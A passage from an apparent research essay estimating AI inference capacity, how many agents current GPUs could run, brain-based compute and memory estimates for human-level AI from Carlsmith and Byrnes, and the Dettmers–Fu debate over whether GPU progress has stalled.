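| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | about 1,800 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | about 150 |

A prompt 16 times as long cuts output 40-fold, because the arithmetic for attention during prefill grows with the square of the prompt's length. However, Epoch AI treats every request as new, while real agents mostly reuse saved caches. On the model marketplace OpenRouter, cached prompts made up over 85% of agents' tokens, and agents used 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for people (Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*). Caching reduces the arithmetic needed but takes up memory, so the shortage becomes one of memory instead of arithmetic.

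Epoch AI has only indirect evidence about demand. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Some of Apple's engineers may spend up to $300 a day, enough for 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. If the 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers who use AI daily used it at these rates, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second.

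Supply at a fixed model size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while Google's token count and the estimated total for all providers have both been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI concludes that a crunch is probably near, if it has not already begun, and that it will affect long-context work first. It expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough that these users may not lose much.

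On Epoch AI's numbers, the supply for 25,000-token prompts is 1.5 to 30 times the demand from software engineers. With demand growing about three times as fast as supply, it would overtake supply between five months and just over three years later. That range is too wide to predict when a crunch would start. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz reports from OpenRouter's data that nearly all the relative growth in tokens comes from cached ones, which take little arithmetic. If so, the tenfold growth exaggerates the need for hardware.

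A later measure shows faster growth in supply. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by the same quarter of 2026. Their combined capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their combined peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. The measure assumes that each agent has 262,000 tokens already cached and adds about 1,000 per request, so memory affects the result much more than in the crunch calculation.

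*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on a Russian technology site, adds that one GB300 can serve eight times as many such agents as an H200, but a Rubin GPU can serve only 2.2 times as many as a GB300. Capacity growth will therefore probably slow. A test on Kimi K3 reached only about half of the calculated throughput.

### How many agents could run at once

The number of agents that a stock of hardware can run is:

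agents at once = GPUs × output tokens per second per GPU × 3,600 ÷ output tokens per agent per hour

The first input is the 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs that Epoch AI counted. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world stock, including these GPUs, at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that designers have sold or shipped, so some may not yet be installed in a data centre.

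The closest measurement of throughput is LMSYS's test of Kimi K3 with coding agents, which works out at 68 tokens per second per GB300. This figure is conservative because K3 is unusually large and its serving software was new. It is about half the 150 that Epoch AI calculates for a smaller model with 128,000-token prompts.

The third input is an agent that writes nonstop at Epoch AI's minimum of 35 tokens per second, or 126,000 tokens per hour. Meta's average of a million tokens per employee per day works out at almost the same rate over an eight-hour day. The result is:

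3.4 million × 68 × 3,600 ÷ 126,000 = 6.6 million agents

Every active agent's cache also has to fit in HBM, which sets a second limit. If each of the 3.4 million GPUs has room for 12 conversations of 128,000 tokens, as in LMSYS's test, memory runs out at about 40 million agents. The table changes one input at a time by a factor of ten.

| Input | Starting value | Agents if it is ten times lower | Agents if it is ten times higher |
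|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 3.4 million | 0.66 million | 66 million |
| Output tokens per second per GPU | 68 | 0.66 million | about 40 million, when memory is full |
| Output tokens per agent per hour | 126,000 | about 40 million, when memory is full | 0.66 million |

The formula only multiplies and divides, so making any of the three inputs worse by some factor cuts the number of agents by the same factor. Adding GPUs raises the number most because they bring their own memory. Faster software or agents that write less can raise it only about sixfold before the caches fill the HBM. However, an agent that writes little spends much of its time waiting for programs to run, so the server could move its cache to ordinary memory in the meantime, and the number could go beyond 40 million.

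The stock is the best-known input, and including the other 60% of the world's computing power would raise the result by a factor of 2.5 at most. Estimates of tokens per agent vary about eightfold. At the upper end, Anthropic's automated researchers cost about $22 per hour, which *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* converts to at most about a million tokens. Throughput varies most, from 68 tokens per second in LMSYS's test to 5,900 in Epoch AI's easiest case. The model's size and the length of its context therefore affect the number of agents more than any plausible error in counting chips.

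Other estimates are compatible with this one. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated 6.8 million in March. Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) starts from projected HBM shipments for 2025 to 2027, because memory limits chip production, and converts them into GB300-equivalent GPUs and then into agents. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33–171 million agents running the best current models. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Two more years at that rate would turn 6.6 million agents into about 72 million, well within that range.

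Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at least eleven times as many as with the frontier models. V4-Pro was built to be cheap to serve, so the difference is another sign of how much the number of agents depends on the model.

### From one capable system to enough copies

The first copy of a new system needs very little hardware. Kimi K3 fits on one B300 server, and a company that has just trained a frontier model owns many thousands of GPUs. Whether the company can run enough copies depends on what it uses them for.

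A company might have enough copies for AI research almost at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario, projected that a leading company would run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. The projection assumes large gains in efficiency and specialised inference chips. A million researchers may also achieve less than one would expect from their number, because somebody has to divide the work among them and combine the results. Epoch AI examined this limit in a July 2026 report.

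Replacing a large part of the workforce would take far more. An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 full-time employees. Matching the hours of the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States would take about 24 million agents. According to *Counting AGIs*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted a similar number of "human-equivalents" soon after AGI arrives.

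The 3.4 million GPUs could run a little over a quarter of those 24 million agents if they did nothing else. But companies also need chips for training, experiments and their existing customers. Li and Bye conservatively assume that 20% of computing power is used for paid inference. At that share, the GPUs would run 1.3 million agents, and reaching 24 million would take about two and a half years of growth at 3.3-fold a year.

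If the first system to match people in all areas needed ten times as much hardware per agent as K3, the wait would be almost two years longer. Better software could shorten it. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, or tenfold every eleven months. Nobody has shown that costs fall as fast for agents doing long, varied jobs.

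The memory shortage adds less delay than either of these. If HBM makers could supply enough memory for only 60% of the GPUs that companies wanted, the stock of GPUs would reach any given size about five months late, as long as it still grew 3.3-fold a year. The delay would be longer if the shortage also slowed that growth, which seems likely if few new plants open before 2028.

Demand may limit the number of agents more than hardware supply does. Selling inference on a fifth of the hardware in Li and Bye's projection would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year at today's prices. Even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye conclude that the build-out could produce more agents than customers will pay for.

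## Estimates from the brain: how much hardware human-level AI would need

The estimate of 6.6 million agents assumes each agent is a copy of Kimi K3. A system that matches people in all areas might need much more or much less hardware than K3, and nobody can measure its needs until it exists. The human brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence, so several writers have estimated how much computing a brain does and used the result as an upper bound for AI.

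The brain does everything people can do with a fixed number of cells and about 20 watts, so a computer big enough to reproduce whatever those cells contribute would be big enough for human-level AI. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith compares this kind of estimate to planning a brick bridge after seeing only one bridge. If that bridge is brick, the number of bricks in it is enough, though a better design might need fewer. If it is steel, the builder first has to work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel. Similarly, estimating from the brain requires working out how many FLOPs do the job of a given number of neurons.

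The minimum hardware for human-level AI could be far below the estimates based on the brain. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said in 2018 that playing chess better than people takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. A superhuman chess program probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses, the junctions between neurons. No one knows whether science is as easy to streamline as chess.

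### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the signals in the brain and estimates the arithmetic needed to reproduce their effects. Neurons communicate through short electrical pulses called spikes, which reach other neurons through synapses. The main calculation is:

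FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOPs per spike at each synapse

The human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Each time a spike reaches a synapse, one FLOP is enough to add its effect to the receiving neuron, and 100 FLOPs allow for more complicated behaviour. The low estimate is therefore 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high estimate is 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

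Models of when a neuron fires need between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10¹¹ neurons again gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Estimates for learning also fall roughly within this range. Carlsmith expects the brain's other signalling, such as that of the glial cells around the neurons, to add little, partly because non-neuronal cells use less energy. One estimate he cites puts a non-neuronal cell's energy use at about 3% of a neuron's.

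The estimate depends heavily on what is counted. Updating every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even with the simplest model. Another group found that a neural network needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron, which comes to about 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain.

Counting synapses could also overstate the hardware needed, just as counting transistors can overstate a GPU's speed. NVIDIA's V100, a GPU from 2017, has 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who did not know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times what the chip can do.

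The other three methods serve as checks:

| Method | What it uses | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | signals between neurons | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional, retina | an estimate for detecting edges and motion, scaled up to the brain | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Functional, retina | neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells, scaled up | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | image-recognition networks, scaled up | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
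| Limit | the brain's energy supply | at most 10¹⁹–7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | data traffic in the brain and in a V100 | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | data traffic in the brain and in supercomputers | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

The functional method takes the computation a machine needs to do one part of the brain's job and scales it up to the whole brain. For example, a small image classifier needs a billion FLOPs per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that a person can recognise. Carlsmith guesses that fully matching human performance would take 100 times more, and that the job uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01–0.1% of the brain's neurons. These two guesses, both of which he calls "very made-up", give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

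The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the compute needed to match the brain. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every FLOP needed to replace the brain's work corresponds to at least one erased bit, matching the brain takes at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. An ordinary 8-bit multiplication circuit erases about 500 bits per multiplication, and assuming the same for each FLOP lowers the bound to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this a strict limit, because the brain might erase fewer bits per useful step.

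The communication method compares how fast data moves within the brain with how fast it moves within a computer, and assumes that the ratio of communication to computation is similar in both. Carlsmith did not vet the estimates from this method.

He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He also considers a narrower case, a model with one unit for every neuron and every synapse. He estimates about a 15% chance that this model needs less than 10¹³ FLOP/s and a 30% chance that it needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵, with a median around 10¹⁵.

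The evidence for these probabilities is thin. Neuroscientists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low numbers. Most importantly for hardware, his FLOP/s figures assume that memory and bandwidth don't limit the machine.

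### Byrnes's revision: 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 10 gigabytes

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from the mechanistic method and adds an estimate of memory. He counts an AI as AGI only if it can do innovative science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also assumes that people have had about three years to make the software efficient after learning how to build AGI.

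His changes to the arithmetic all lower the result. He thinks 10¹⁴ is a better estimate of the number of synapses than 10¹⁵, a figure he traces to an unexplained number in a talk and some generous rounding. He thinks neurons fire closer to 0.1 times a second than once a second, when each neuron is weighted by its number of synapses. He allows one FLOP per spike because one model of cortical neurons needs only simple logic. In that model, a branch of the neuron responds if about ten neighbouring synapses fire together, and the neuron combines the branches' responses.

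With these values, the brain needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes uses 10¹⁴ as a conservative ceiling, and thinks the true figure could be much lower because programmers could implement the brain's learning method directly instead of simulating neurons. He suggests this could cut the requirement by perhaps a factor of 100, but says he offers no justification for that number. He illustrates the possible saving with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 MHz. A perfectly accurate emulator struggled to run at full speed on a 3 GHz computer, while rougher emulators ran the same games on 25 MHz machines.

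Byrnes estimates the brain's memory by comparing it with GPT-3. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 GB and that it knows about 100 times as much as a person about subjects like grammar, celebrities and insects. A person's knowledge of these subjects would then take 1 GB. Brain scans and injuries suggest that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, handles this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB, or 100 billion bits. Learning 100 bits every second for 25 years, a rate Byrnes considers high, would also come to about 10 GB.

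This works out at a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes attributes the low figure partly to duplication. Each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately, while an image-recognition program learns this once and applies it everywhere. More generally, a synapse both stores information and computes with it, so a fact that the brain needs in 1,000 different calculations may take up 1,000 synapses.

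### Checking the numbers against one graphics card

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single RTX 4090, NVIDIA's top gaming card when he wrote, could run such an AGI at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster.

| | Byrnes's estimate | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Long-term memory, 2023 estimate | at most about 10 GB | 24 GB |
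| Long-term memory, 2024 correction | at most about 100 GB | 24 GB |
| Reading the whole memory | no figure | 100 times a second for 10 GB |

The card's arithmetic speed is 17% below the ceiling, which hardly matters for an estimate this rough. Byrnes assumed the card had 16 GB of memory, but it has 24 GB, so 10 GB fits easily.

However, the card can't read 10 GB often enough to use all its arithmetic capacity unless it uses each number many times, because it can do about 83 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte. A language model serving a single user uses each weight once per read. With 8-bit weights, it would get only about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s out of the card, a fiftieth of Byrnes's ceiling. If his explanation for the brain's spare synapses is right, the card could close this gap by reading one copy of a fact and applying it in many calculations at once, as long as those calculations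 happen while the copy is still on the chip.

The card also needs room for short-term information, such as how recently each neuron fired. The cortex has about 20 billion neurons, so storing one byte for each would take 20 GB, which is too much for the card when added to 10 GB of knowledge. Byrnes expects the short-term information to take up little space, and he thinks the software can probably treat groups of about 100 neurons as single units, which would let everything fit.

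In June 2024 Byrnes corrected his memory estimate after a reader pointed to Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Compressed text of that length would take about 3 GB, and Peek also memorised phone books, which compress less well. Byrnes is now comfortable only with "≲ 100 GB". He says this hardly affects his conclusion, but holding 100 GB in GPU memory would take five RTX 4090s. A single card could keep part of the information in the PC's ordinary memory, but reading all 100 GB over its link to the PC, at about 32 GB/s, would take about three seconds. The 75% therefore depends heavily on either the true memory requirement being well under 100 GB or most of the knowledge being unused at any moment.

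### The objections

Most forecasters expected AGI to need far more computing power. When Byrnes wrote, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted how much an AI of human ability would use five years after its first demonstration. Their median was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is 3,000 times his ceiling and equal to about 3,600 RTX 4090s. A later copy of what appears to be the same question, Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019), shows 126 forecasters with a median of 1.6 × 10¹⁷. The forecast is very uncertain, and its middle half runs from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would take only four or five of these cards, to 5.4 × 10¹⁹.

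Byrnes suggests that part of the disagreement comes from how AGI is defined. The Metaculus test sets a much lower bar than his own, which is von Neumann's ability, so a very large language model might pass it by brute force, and such a model would be expensive to run. He doubts that brute force would reach his own bar without new ideas.

**Memory bandwidth.** One commenter on the post accepts 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second but argues that a GPU could not process them efficiently. Each neuron connects to only about a thousand of the brain's 100 billion neurons, while GPUs are fast only at multiplying full tables of numbers. Filling in the missing connections with zeros would raise the compute needed to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Skipping them would require fetching about a byte for each operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes per second, which would take 100 RTX 4090s.

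Byrnes replies that software need not copy the wiring. He also thinks most knowledge lies dormant during any one thought. People often fail to connect a painting with an old drawing until a friend reminds them of the drawing, which would be odd if the brain searched its whole memory several times a second. Mixture-of-experts models already work this way in part. K3, for example, reads only 16 of 896 experts per layer for each token. After his 2024 correction, Byrnes still mostly expected memory not to be the bottleneck, and thought researchers would have many ways around it if it was.

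If every synapse stores a useful number, the brain holds far more than 100 GB. Carlsmith notes that 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses at about a byte each would fill the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Another commenter, a computer engineer who works on inference chips, counts 68 TB of weights and concludes that matching the brain would take 960 data-centre GPUs, costing about $50 million with the surrounding equipment. He calculates that the arithmetic alone would take only 17 GPUs.

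Byrnes asks what those terabytes could contain. By 2023, programs could recognise speech, label images and control robots reasonably well, and he believes each would compress to under a gigabyte. A third commenter objects that Byrnes nearly assumes his conclusion by treating a 2022 language model as already having all the knowledge that human-level language needs. The commenter also suspects that spare capacity helps a system learn, even if the knowledge it ends up with takes up little space.

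Byrnes came to agree with the point about learning. In his 2024 notes he suggests that a brain tracks a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would explain why developers often get better results by training a large model and compressing it than by training a small one. He estimates that the hypotheses matter for less than 1% of the brain's signals, so a system that has finished most of its learning could mostly ignore them. If that estimate is wrong, the memory needed would be much closer to the synapse count.

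**Trade-off between storage and arithmetic.** Jacob Cannell, who has argued that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory limits, read a draft of the post. By Byrnes's account, Cannell objected that compact storage takes more arithmetic to use, so the brain may need less arithmetic because it stores information wastefully.

Byrnes tests this by comparing the language areas of the brain with GPT-3. If those areas account for a tenth of the brain's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a thought lasting 0.3 seconds takes 3 × 10¹² FLOPs. He estimates that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 take 3 × 10¹¹, so GPT-3 appears to need a tenth as much computation. The usual rule of six FLOPs per parameter for the two passes gives about 10¹², or a third as much. If the brain needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, as his own preferred inputs suggest, GPT-3 needs more computation than the language areas. The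 ceiling would then also be ten times too high, and a graphics card would have spare compute for unpacking compressed knowledge. The comparison also assumes that a thought and one step of GPT-3 accomplish similar amounts, which nobody has shown.

**Missing algorithms.** Byrnes worries most that the brain may use some important principle that reduces the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, and that researchers may not find it even after building AGI. They would then compensate with sheer scale, and AGI would stay expensive. He has no strong reply to this, though he expects people to find the principle within a few years. Carlsmith's figures also assume the right software and don't account for how hard it is to write.

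Byrnes accepts that evolution has finely tuned some of the brain, but thinks that a small team could reproduce what matters by trial and error. He also sees parts of the brain as workarounds for slow nerve signals, which a chip doesn't need. Others expect evolution's tuning to keep engineers from matching the brain for a long time.

A Metaculus forecaster makes a physical version of the argument, that biology probably computes within a factor of a few hundred of the minimum energy. Byrnes points out that nerve fibres use energy to carry spikes from one place to another without computing anything. A single spike in the cortex also releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT, the unit of thermal energy, at body temperature, and he doubts that each spike does millions of FLOPs of necessary work. Even if a chip used 1,000 times as much power as the brain, its electricity would cost about $2 an hour at 10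 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### How 2026 models compare

To serve one conversation, a model needs about two FLOPs per active parameter for each token it writes. The table assumes 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's compute-crunch estimate, and gives each gap from Byrnes's figures in orders of magnitude. The last row uses Nesov's outside estimate of a 2026 closed flagship, with 1.3 trillion active parameters and 10 trillion total, stored at 4 bits each.

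| Model | Arithmetic while writing | Gap to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Stored weights | Gap to 10 GB | Gap to 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 3.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 1.5 below | over 800 GB | 1.9 above | 0.9 above |
| Kimi K3 | 7.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 1.1 below | 1.56 TB | 2.2 above | 1.2 above |
| Closed flagship (estimate) | 9.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | about equal | 5 TB | 2.7 above | 1.7 above |

Current models therefore use no more arithmetic per conversation than Byrnes's ceiling for the brain, but they store 8 to 500 times as much as he thinks a person learns. K3 uses 4.3 orders of magnitude less compute than the Metaculus figure of 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the estimated flagship uses 3.2 orders of magnitude less. The memory comparison reverses if each synapse holds a byte, because a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would then store 100 TB, 64 times as much as K3.

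K3 needs more arithmetic per second when the tokens it reads are counted too. Suppose a coding agent sends it 100,000 tokens, 90% of them already cached, and gets 2,000 tokens back. K3 then processes 12,000 new tokens in the 57 seconds it takes to write the answer, an average of 4.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s excluding attention. That is still within a factor of about two of the ceiling.

The memory gap keeps these models off a gaming card. Google's Gemma 4 31B would take 15.5 GB at 4-bit and fit on an RTX 4090, where it would generate at most about 65 tokens per second, but K3's weights would fill 65 of these cards. The gap matters less in a data centre, because users share the weights. When a GB300 rack runs as many 128,000-token conversations with K3 as fit in its memory, each one takes up about 4.3 GB, including its share of the weights, which is less than half of Byrnes's 10 GB.

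Copies of the kind of AGI he expects might not be able to share weights. He thinks an AGI must keep learning while it works, which would gradually give each copy its own weights. If the differences between copies were small, an operator could store only those differences. Otherwise, an H100 would hold eight copies if each took 10 GB and none if each took 100 GB.

### Why the estimates say little about the first system

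Both authors estimate what it takes to run a finished system. Their numbers therefore bear most directly on how many copies people could run once the software exists. The world's stock of AI chips, equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May 2026, can do about 2 × 10²² 16-bit FLOP/s. Ignoring memory and the losses that keep real systems below their peak speed, that would support:

| Arithmetic per copy | Source of the figure | Copies on the world's stock |
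|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Byrnes's ceiling | 200 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" | 20 million |
| 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Metaculus median | about 120,000 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | Carlsmith's outer figure | 20 |

Under the estimates in the first two rows, hardware would limit the spread of AGI for a few years at most. Under the third, there would be enough copies of AGI to speed up research but far too few to replace a large part of the workforce.

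The first human-level system could need much more hardware than mature ones. Its developers might use an inefficient method that barely runs on the world's largest cluster, and the savings Byrnes expects would come only later. He thinks the first system could also run on a small cluster, because researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, and a start-up or university group might find a better method first.

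Training the system also takes compute. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer fast enough to run a human-level AI might therefore be far too slow to train one.

People seem to need much less computing to learn. Byrnes estimates that growing from a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the computing of one year of the adult's work. He contrasts this with a claim by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the ratio for AI would be several hundred million. Under Nesov's estimates for 2026, a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs takes about 450,000 times the computing that the flagship model uses in a year of nonstop writing.

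Nobody has a settled explanation for the difference. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI, has argued that a brain of human size would learn best from millions of years of experience, and that early humans didn't live long enough. Byrnes thinks this explains only part of the difference. He doubts the brain stores enough to need so much experience, and suspects it learns by different rules from today's models.

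If an AI could learn with as little computation as a person does, it would need about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, or 20 years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A thousand RTX 4090s could do that much arithmetic in nine days if the work divided perfectly among them. The 2026 training run in Nesov's estimate is about 20,000 times larger. The figure for a person leaves out the evolution that shaped the newborn's brain, and no one knows how much of evolution's search AI developers would have to repeat.

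## Dettmers against Fu: is hardware progress at its end?

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published on 10 December 2025, Tim Dettmers argues that AGI will never arrive, largely because GPUs have stopped improving in any way that matters. Dettmers is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, and he ran the experiments that favoured 4-bit weights. Within a week, Dan Fu published a reply, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu teaches at UC San Diego and leads kernel research at Together AI, a company that serves open models.

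### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers begins with data movement, since a chip has to bring numbers together from different places before it can compute on them. Smaller transistors keep reducing the resources needed for computing, but he says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. For example, a processor's small and large caches use the same kind of memory cell, but the large ones are slower because they are further from the arithmetic units. He claims that a chip with 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) would be easy to build but useless, because no memory could supply data fast enough. To read as many bytes per FLOP as an H100, it would need a memory bandwidth of about 34,000 TB/s, nearly 1,800 times that of a Rubin GPU.

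Most of this is sound. Fetching a number from outside the chip takes hundreds of times as much energy as calculating with it. But Dettmers overstates some details. Delay grows with the square of distance only along a plain wire, and designers insert repeaters that make it grow roughly in proportion to distance. He also writes that memory fills almost all of a chip's area, but even on a Cerebras wafer, SRAM takes up only half.

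Dettmers infers that the transformer is close to physically optimal, because its feed-forward blocks compute locally and its attention blocks gather distant information in nearly the simplest way possible. He therefore expects very little from new kinds of attention. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is evidence against that expectation, since at a million tokens it needs a tenth of V3.2's cache and about a quarter of its arithmetic. These savings make long conversations cheaper to run, but they don't necessarily make the model more capable.

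Dettmers then states as a general rule that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources, because physical resources get in each other's way as they accumulate and new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones. His main example is particle physics, where ever more expensive experiments have not shown how to complete the standard model, the theory of fundamental particles. The pattern has also been measured in language models. According to the magazine Asterisk, OpenAI found in 2020 that ten times the compute lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting text, by about 11%. At that rate, halving the loss takes nearly a million times as much compute.

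In his account, GPUs used to hide this cost by improving exponentially. He thinks their performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and attributes later gains to features that designers could add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores (circuits that multiply whole matrices), HBM, hardware that copies data in the background, and finally 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Further changes to number formats would save memory but lose speed, or the reverse. He still expects faster HBM and cheaper packaging. Better racks and data centres will help too, but he thinks those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027, leaving "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

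If scaling stops bringing worthwhile gains, the big AI companies' hardware could become a liability. Dettmers thinks better software could let a small operator serve a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI serves its own. Small operators can't do this yet because large models need many users to run efficiently. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was cheap to run only with thousands of simultaneous users.

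### Fu's reply

Fu accepts that the constraints are real but argues that current systems are far from their limits, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). He makes three points:

- Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic, and inference often uses less than 10%.
- Released models are a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older chips. Clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to produce a model.
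- Existing models are already useful for difficult work, including writing GPU kernels with a person guiding them.

Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Dettmers told listeners to use AI agents or be left behind. This is a limited concession, since he wrote in a post that month that running coding agents in parallel speeds up software engineering but that the gain doesn't carry over to most other work. He had spent more than 100 hours building an agent system for his own email, then timed it and found that Gmail was faster.

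Fu said that agents had crossed a threshold even for writing kernels, though he compared them to interns, who need clear context, small tasks and an expert to check their work. Dettmers and Fu also agreed that AI's impact will come from useful products spreading through the economy, but they still disagree about GPUs.

### What a dollar has bought since 2018

Epoch AI has measured how much arithmetic buyers of AI chips get for their money. It multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many calculations at half the precision doesn't raise the result. In constant 2025 dollars, the average dollar spent on chips bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The amount grew about 49% a year, with a margin of error from 36% to 66%.

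Over a longer period, Epoch AI finds that NVIDIA's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast, so it offers 37 times the performance per dollar. This comparison overstates progress since 2018, because the P100 had no tensor cores. NVIDIA introduced them in 2017 with the V100, which was about six times as fast as the P100 at 16-bit. But even if the V100 had cost no more than the P100, performance per dollar would have risen another sixfold since the V100, or about 25% a year, so it did not peak in 2018. The V100 actually cost more, so the true gain is larger.

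Price-performance has improved unevenly. It grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. An earlier Epoch AI study estimated a doubling time of 2.3 years for 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 1.7 years in the newer data. The two studies measure slightly different things, but together they show no sign of a slowdown.

Speed at a fixed precision has also kept rising. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that chips' 16-bit speed grew by 36% a year. NVIDIA's specifications give a similar rate, from 990 trillion operations a second for the H100 in 2022 to about 4,000 trillion for Rubin in 2026. Lower precision therefore accounts for only part of the progress.

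Dettmers's case is stronger for memory, which Epoch AI's measure leaves out. Its data imply prices of about $37,000 for a GB200 and $42,000 for a GB300, compared with $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. Dividing each chip's specifications by its price gives:

| Per dollar, with the H100 as 1 | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Memory capacity | 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
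| Memory bandwidth | 1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The step from GB200 to GB300 fits Dettmers's description well. The GB300 adds computing speed only at 4-bit precision, the last one-off feature on his list, and its memory bandwidth per dollar is lower. Rubin should reverse that decline because it reads memory 2.4 times as fast as the GB300. Only a price above roughly $100,000 would cancel the improvement, and the rising cost of HBM4 would add far less than that.

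Bandwidth per GPU has also grown faster than 16-bit arithmetic speed from the H100 to Rubin, the opposite of what would follow from Dettmers's argument about data movement.

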